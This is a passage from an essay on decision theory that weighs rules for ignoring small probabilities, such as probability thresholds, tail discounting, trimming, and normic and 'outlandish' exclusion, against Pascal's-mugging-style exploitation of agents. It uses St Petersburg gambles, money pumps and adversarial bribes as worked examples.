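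With the threshold, an adversary can no longer make up for a lack of credibility by naming a larger reward, which took no effort. He has to become slightly more believable, and once the agent's probability for his claim passes ε, he can ask for anything. Forging a document or keeping a small promise might be enough. The infinite-outcome case is similar, because an agent who gives God's existence a probability above ε still has infinite expected utility from wagering.

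An adversary may also be able to avoid the threshold without becoming more credible. Suppose the agent thinks humanity has a 50% chance of a good future, which the agent values at 10²⁷ units. A stranger says he will guarantee the good future if the agent leaks the secret, and the agent assigns its usual probability of 10⁻²⁰ to his being honest. Leaking the secret would then raise the probability of the good future by 5 × 10⁻²¹, which is worth 5 million units, five times what the agent would lose by leaking it. The good and bad futures each have a probability of about a half, so a rule that ignores low-probability outcomes would exclude neither.

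The agent could instead screen states of the world, such as the state in which the stranger is honest. Razdan mentions both outcomes and conditional promises in describing the screening step, so the step may be meant to screen out this offer. Kosonen calls the approach state discounting and discusses in her thesis how hard it is to decide what counts as one state.

### The chance that the agent's own reasoning has failed

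Razdan avoids an arbitrary choice of ε by setting it to the probability of the "Cognitive Skepticism Hypothesis", the hypothesis that the agent's reasoning is systematically defective or its perception of the decision is fundamentally mistaken. This covers hardware faults, corrupted software, false sensor readings and deception. A designer can estimate the probability from failure rates, and Razdan suggests it might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less for a well-designed system. The agent should ignore any hypothesis less probable than ε.

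Razdan argues that if a hypothesis is less likely than a cognitive failure, such a failure better explains any evidence for it. The paper compares this threshold to a black hole's event horizon, because once a hypothesis falls below it, "no evidence can lift it back above".

This is false for perfectly ordinary evidence. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin 40 times and the agent reads the record. Any particular sequence has a probability of 1/2⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹², a hundredth of the probability that the agent's cognition has failed. Yet the agent should believe what it reads. If the coin fell that way, a working agent would read exactly this sequence. If its cognition had failed and it were seeing a random record, it would have only a 1/2⁴⁰ chance of seeing this one. By Bayes' theorem, the odds in favour of the record are

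(1/2⁴⁰ × 1) : (10⁻¹⁰ × 1/2⁴⁰) = 10¹⁰ : 1.

The argument doesn't account for how many different things a faulty agent might perceive. A failure could produce any observation, but it makes hardly any particular one likely.

It does work when the failure would produce the same evidence that the agent sees. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 10⁻¹² to a stranger having magical powers, and 10⁻¹⁰ to someone feeding it false perceptions to convince it that he has them. Both hypotheses predict any wonders it then sees equally well, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 against magic. This is a good reason to distrust hypotheses that a deceiver would want the agent to believe. It doesn't justify ignoring every probability below some threshold, because it depends on the content of the hypothesis and on who gains if the agent believes it.

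A hypothesis that is always less likely than cognitive failure may still be the only one that bears on the decision. For example, suppose a control system can press one of two buttons, and the first has a 10⁻¹¹ chance of causing a disaster. If the system's cognition has failed, it has no idea what either button does, so that possibility gives it little reason to prefer one to the other. The chance of disaster does give it a reason to prefer the second. Razdan answers that an agent that takes such a hypothesis seriously must take its own failure even more seriously, and so lose confidence in its decisions. But being less confident about both buttons doesn't give the system a reason to press the first.

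The failure probability is also hard to estimate. A machine that fails once in a million hours has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given hour and about a 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of failing in a given second, so its ε depends on how long a decision takes. If one in a thousand messages that reach the agent successfully deceives it, its chance of being fundamentally mistaken about an offer is far higher than 10⁻¹⁰, and a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would make it ignore many serious risks. Razdan replies to a similar worry about nuclear meltdowns that most catastrophic risks are far more probable than cognitive failure, and that specialised safety analyses can use other thresholds. The first reply depends on the failure probability being tiny, and in making the second, Razdan accepts that the threshold is wrong for some of the most important decisions.

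Razdan also suggests that a committee of agents could use a lower ε, because a majority is much less likely to fail than a single member. If three agents each fail independently with probability 10⁻¹⁰, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. But if 1% of each agent's failures come from a cause they all share, such as a flaw in common software, the committee fails with probability at least 10⁻¹², however many members it has. Copies of one AI system share nearly everything, so a stranger who can deceive one can probably deceive the others.

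A lower ε lets the committee consider rarer risks, but it also makes the committee listen to strangers whom a single agent would have ignored. On this approach, more reliable agents can be swayed by less believable bribes.

### Splitting outcomes

An outcome's probability depends on how finely the agent describes it. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-a-billion chance of melting down. If the agent distinguishes meltdowns by which of 100 equally likely places cracks first, each has a probability of 10⁻¹¹. With a threshold of ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the agent ignores all of them, although it would have considered "a meltdown" as a single outcome. Barrington (2022) raises a related problem in *Deontological decision theory*. Once an agent excludes a state, it won't accept any bet on that state, even one unrelated to the original decision.

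The St Petersburg gamble is an example of splitting. The agent dropped the prizes for 34 or more tosses because the most likely of them has a probability of only 6 × 10⁻¹¹. But the chance that the coin takes at least 34 tosses is 1/2³³, or about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is above the threshold. If the agent lists those prizes as one outcome, it has to keep them, and the expected utility is infinite again. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the total probability of the prizes the agent drops always equals the probability of the last prize it keeps.

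An agent that ignores very small probabilities can end up ignoring every possible outcome. A shuffled deck of 52 cards, for example, can be in any of about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, and an agent that considers them one by one would ignore them all. Smith avoids this by letting the threshold ε vary from lottery to lottery. Razdan adds that ε must be no larger than the probability of the most likely outcome, which for the deck is about 10⁻⁶⁸. But Razdan also requires ε to be at least as large as the probability of cognitive failure. That probability is far higher than 10⁻⁶⁸, so no ε meets both conditions unless the agent groups the orders into fewer, more probable outcomes.

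A better solution is tail discounting, one of several versions that Kosonen compares. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed share of the probability at each end. Splitting an outcome into equally good parts doesn't change its rank. For the St Petersburg gamble, ignoring the best 10⁻¹⁰ of the probability removes every prize for 35 or more tosses and most of the chance of the prize for 34. The rest is worth about 33.3, however the agent describes the gamble.

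Pruss (2022) suggests trimming the extremes instead of dropping them. The agent replaces every utility above some high level T with T, and every utility below some low level t with t. In the St Petersburg gamble, the smallest prize that the player has at most a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of exceeding is 2³⁴. If T is set at that prize, the first 33 prizes add 1 each to the expected utility, and the rest, which now count as 2³⁴ each, add 2 in total, so the gamble is worth 35. Trimming is similar to bounding the utility function, except that the bounds depend on the gamble.

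Both methods solve the splitting problem, but neither makes the agent refuse the stranger's offer to make a likely good future slightly more likely. The good future has a probability of one half, far more than the agent ignores, so the agent counts the extra 5 × 10⁻²¹ in full. Tarsney's theorem about sure improvements applies to tail discounting too.

### Small risks that add up

An agent that takes a 10⁻¹⁰ risk of disaster a billion times has nearly a 10% chance of disaster overall. If its threshold is slightly above 10⁻¹⁰ and it considers each decision separately, it ignores the risk every time. Similarly, if Buffon's man disregards his chance of dying each day for a year, he disregards a total chance of about 3.5%.

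The natural reply is that the agent should evaluate policies instead of single acts. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats seatbelts this way. A seatbelt hardly affects the risk of dying on any one journey, but people have reason to wear one because it reduces their overall risk of dying on the road.

It isn't clear how many decisions belong to one policy. If everyone on Earth ignored a risk that is negligible over one lifetime, many people might still die from it. This matters for software because a designer may run a million copies of an agent that each take 1,000 such risks. To keep the combined probability of the ignored risks to at most 1 in 1,000, the designer must set ε no higher than 10⁻¹² for each decision, which is again below Razdan's minimum.

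Grouping decisions also helps adversaries. Suppose 2 × 10¹⁰ strangers make offers, and each has an independent 10⁻²⁰ chance of being honest. Paying all of them has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of bringing at least one reward. An agent that ignores each offer when judged separately would have to take the policy of paying them all seriously.

Pruss thinks the biggest objection to ignoring small probabilities comes from the long run, since everyone should assign a non-negligible probability to living for ever. He thinks trimming can answer this objection. Using total utilities over the agent's whole life seems to help, because a billion small risks then add up before the agent trims anything.

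Repetition can also count against expected-utility maximisers, as it did with the 10,000 strangers. In a dialogue by Kosonen, Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. Heads creates an enormous number of happy planets, and tails gives everyone on Earth 50 years of excruciating pain. Satan will repeat the offer every 50 years, some 20 million times, but the chance that the coin ever lands heads is one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts because the expected utility is so high. Kosonen points out that refusing is overwhelmingly likely to be the better policy in the long run.

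### Dominated options and sure losses

An agent that ignores probabilities below a threshold may choose an option that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* discusses an example by Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson. One action yields 1 unit in all three possible states, while another yields 1 in the first two and −1 in the third. An agent that ignores the third state is indifferent between them.

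Martin Smith suggests breaking such ties by ordinary expected utility, which counts every state. The agent then never chooses a dominated option, as long as the expected utilities are finite. De Blanc's open-minded agents couldn't use this tie-break, because none of their options has a finite expected utility.

The tie-break applies only when the two actions are otherwise equally good. If the second action yields 1.01 in the first two states, the agent prefers it, however bad its outcome in the third state. An adversary who can't bribe the agent with an improbable reward can therefore get it to risk an improbable disaster by offering a tiny gain. For a gain of 0.01, the agent would accept a 10⁻¹¹ chance of losing 10¹⁵ units, which an expected-utility maximiser would give up as much as 10,000 units to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proof by Yoaav Isaacs that Nicholas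 Smith's principle, together with another principle Smith accepts, leads agents to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

A threshold can also lead to a sure loss. Let ε be 10⁻¹⁰, and suppose a ticket gives a 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of 10¹² units. The agent values the ticket at 200 units, so it prefers the ticket to a certain 100. Now suppose the agent will receive the ticket only if two coins both land heads.

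1. The agent's chance of the prize is now 5 × 10⁻¹¹, so it values its position at zero. It pays 1 unit to receive a certain 100 on two heads instead of the ticket.
2. If the coins do land heads, the agent prefers the ticket again and pays another unit to swap the 100 for it.

The agent ends up with what it would have had anyway, minus 1 or 2 units. An expected-utility maximiser, with bounded or unbounded utilities, would not make both trades. This agent does because its preference between the two options reverses when both are made conditional on the same coin-toss outcome, which violates the independence axiom.

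An agent that foresees the second trade will refuse the first. It could also make a plan at the start and stick to it. Kosonen examines both kinds of response and still considers the money pump based on independence a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to discount small probabilities. This vulnerability seems a serious drawback in a rule meant to prevent exploitation.

### Ignoring what is abnormal

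Martin Smith has a rule of his own, which ignores abnormal possibilities instead of improbable ones. A possibility is abnormal to the extent that it would need special explanation, given the agent's evidence. The agent ignores states above some level of abnormality and weighs the rest by their probabilities as usual. (*De minimis* is a legal term for matters too small to consider, and "normic" refers to what is normal.)

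Smith imagines a shopper choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one passes some diplomatic buildings, so there is a slightly higher chance of hitting an envoy's car, wrecking vital negotiations and starting a nuclear war. In an expected-utility calculation, this remote chance could outweigh the length of the drive and the price of the food. Smith's rule lets the shopper ignore it, because a trip to the shops that ended in nuclear war would need a great deal of explanation.

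Lundgren and Stefánsson object that the rule would also let people ignore treatable diseases and high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in building materials. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Someone booking a holiday may ignore the possibility of having Lyme disease if they have no symptoms and know of no tick bite. If they then find a bite, the disease would need less explanation, and they may have to consider it. Similarly, high radon in a particular sample would need special explanation if the sample had already passed a thorough test, but not just because the average is low.

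Splitting outcomes causes less trouble under this rule. "A or B" needs only as much explanation as whichever of the two needs less, so the agent can't divide a normal possibility into parts that are all abnormal. The agent will not ignore any particular order of a shuffled deck, since no order needs more explanation than any other.

For the same reason, the rule doesn't protect the agent from an honest St Petersburg gamble, though it may protect against a stranger with magical powers. A long run of tails is just as normal as any other sequence of the same length, so the agent still counts every prize and the expected utility stays infinite.

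Repeated risks are a bigger problem for this rule than for a probability threshold. Suppose a machine has 10,000 valves, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and any failure would need a special explanation. There is a 63% chance that at least one valve fails. Yet "at least one valve fails" is no more normal than the most normal single failure, so an agent that may ignore each single failure may also ignore the possibility that at least one occurs. Martin Smith (2026) argues in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* that reinterpreting the theory can partly avoid the criticism that risks add up.

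His rule also permits the agent to ignore abnormal risks but doesn't require it to, so a designer who adopts the rule still has to decide whether the agent will ignore them or choose by full expected utility.

### Ignoring what is outlandish

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two offers. In one, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. In the other, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In return for the same pocket change, the warlord promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would walk away from the man and accept the warlord's offer, even if both offers had the same expected value. A probability threshold can't explain this, because snow in Los Angeles may be just as improbable as the man's honesty.

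Kaczmarek says the difference is that snow fits our understanding of the world and magic does not. He first proposes letting agents ignore possible worlds that are far enough from their best model of the actual one. But people are often unsure which model is right, and averaging the distances across models can give the wrong result. In his example, an agent gives 49% of its credence to each of two models and 2% to a third. The event that only the third model supports has an average distance of 98.2, while the other two possible events each average 102.49. With a cutoff of 100, the agent would ignore those two and treat the remaining event as certain.

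He therefore brings probability back in by calling an outcome outlandish if it occurs only in models that the agent scarcely believes and that together receive a tiny share of its credence. Considering the models together makes it harder to turn an ordinary possibility into an outlandish one by splitting the models that support it. But the agent still needs a threshold for what counts as tiny, and Kaczmarek's rule, like both Smiths', permits the agent to ignore outcomes but doesn't require it to.

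Kaczmarek does not claim that his principle prevents all exploitation. The warlord could still be lying about the medicine, for example. But the principle stops the mugger from making up for an implausible story with a larger reward, because at some point the reward exceeds what any individual could realistically deliver. If that limit is 8 billion lives and the agent gives the promise a one-in-a-billion chance, the promise is worth at most 8 lives. For ordinary promises, the principle has much the same effect as a bounded utility function, without changing what the agent values.

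How low this limit is depends on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that finds it plausible that humanity will have 10³⁰ descendants would not regard a small effect on their survival as outlandish. An adversary might then do better by posing as a researcher with a plan to reduce extinction risk than by claiming to be a magician.

### Evidence that is too coarse

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* considers four objections to ignoring small probabilities: that any threshold is arbitrary, that it is implausible for the principles of choice to change at a threshold, that the agent will ignore important outcomes, and that the rule gives the agent poor guidance, or none, about options below the threshold. The essay argues that these objections are much weaker if the agent rounds down because of the limits of its evidence. Evidence usually can't settle the exact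 probability of a very improbable outcome, and in some such cases there is good reason to treat that probability as zero.

Razdan's paper also compares the threshold to the limit beyond which a microscope cannot resolve finer detail, which suits this argument better than the comparison to cognitive failure. The agent knows the probability of a particular sequence of 40 coin tosses very precisely, so it has no reason to round it down. But it cannot tell whether a stranger's chance of having magical powers is 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻³⁰. If the stranger promises 10²⁷ units of utility for an act that loses the agent 10⁶, the agent should accept at the first probability and refuse at the second.

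The reason for rounding to zero is less obvious. If the agent's evidence shows only that a probability is between zero and 10⁻¹², zero is the lowest value consistent with it. An agent that spread its confidence evenly over that range would use 5 × 10⁻¹³, and a promise of 10²⁷ would then have an expected value of 5 × 10¹⁴. To justify using zero, the agent needs either a reason to think the true probability is much closer to the bottom of the range or a rule for choosing a probability when the evidence doesn't give a single one.

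The agent should round a small probability down to zero only when making a decision, and keep the original probability in its beliefs. If it stored the zero instead, no later evidence could convince it that a stranger's improbable claim was true or that an improbable danger was real.
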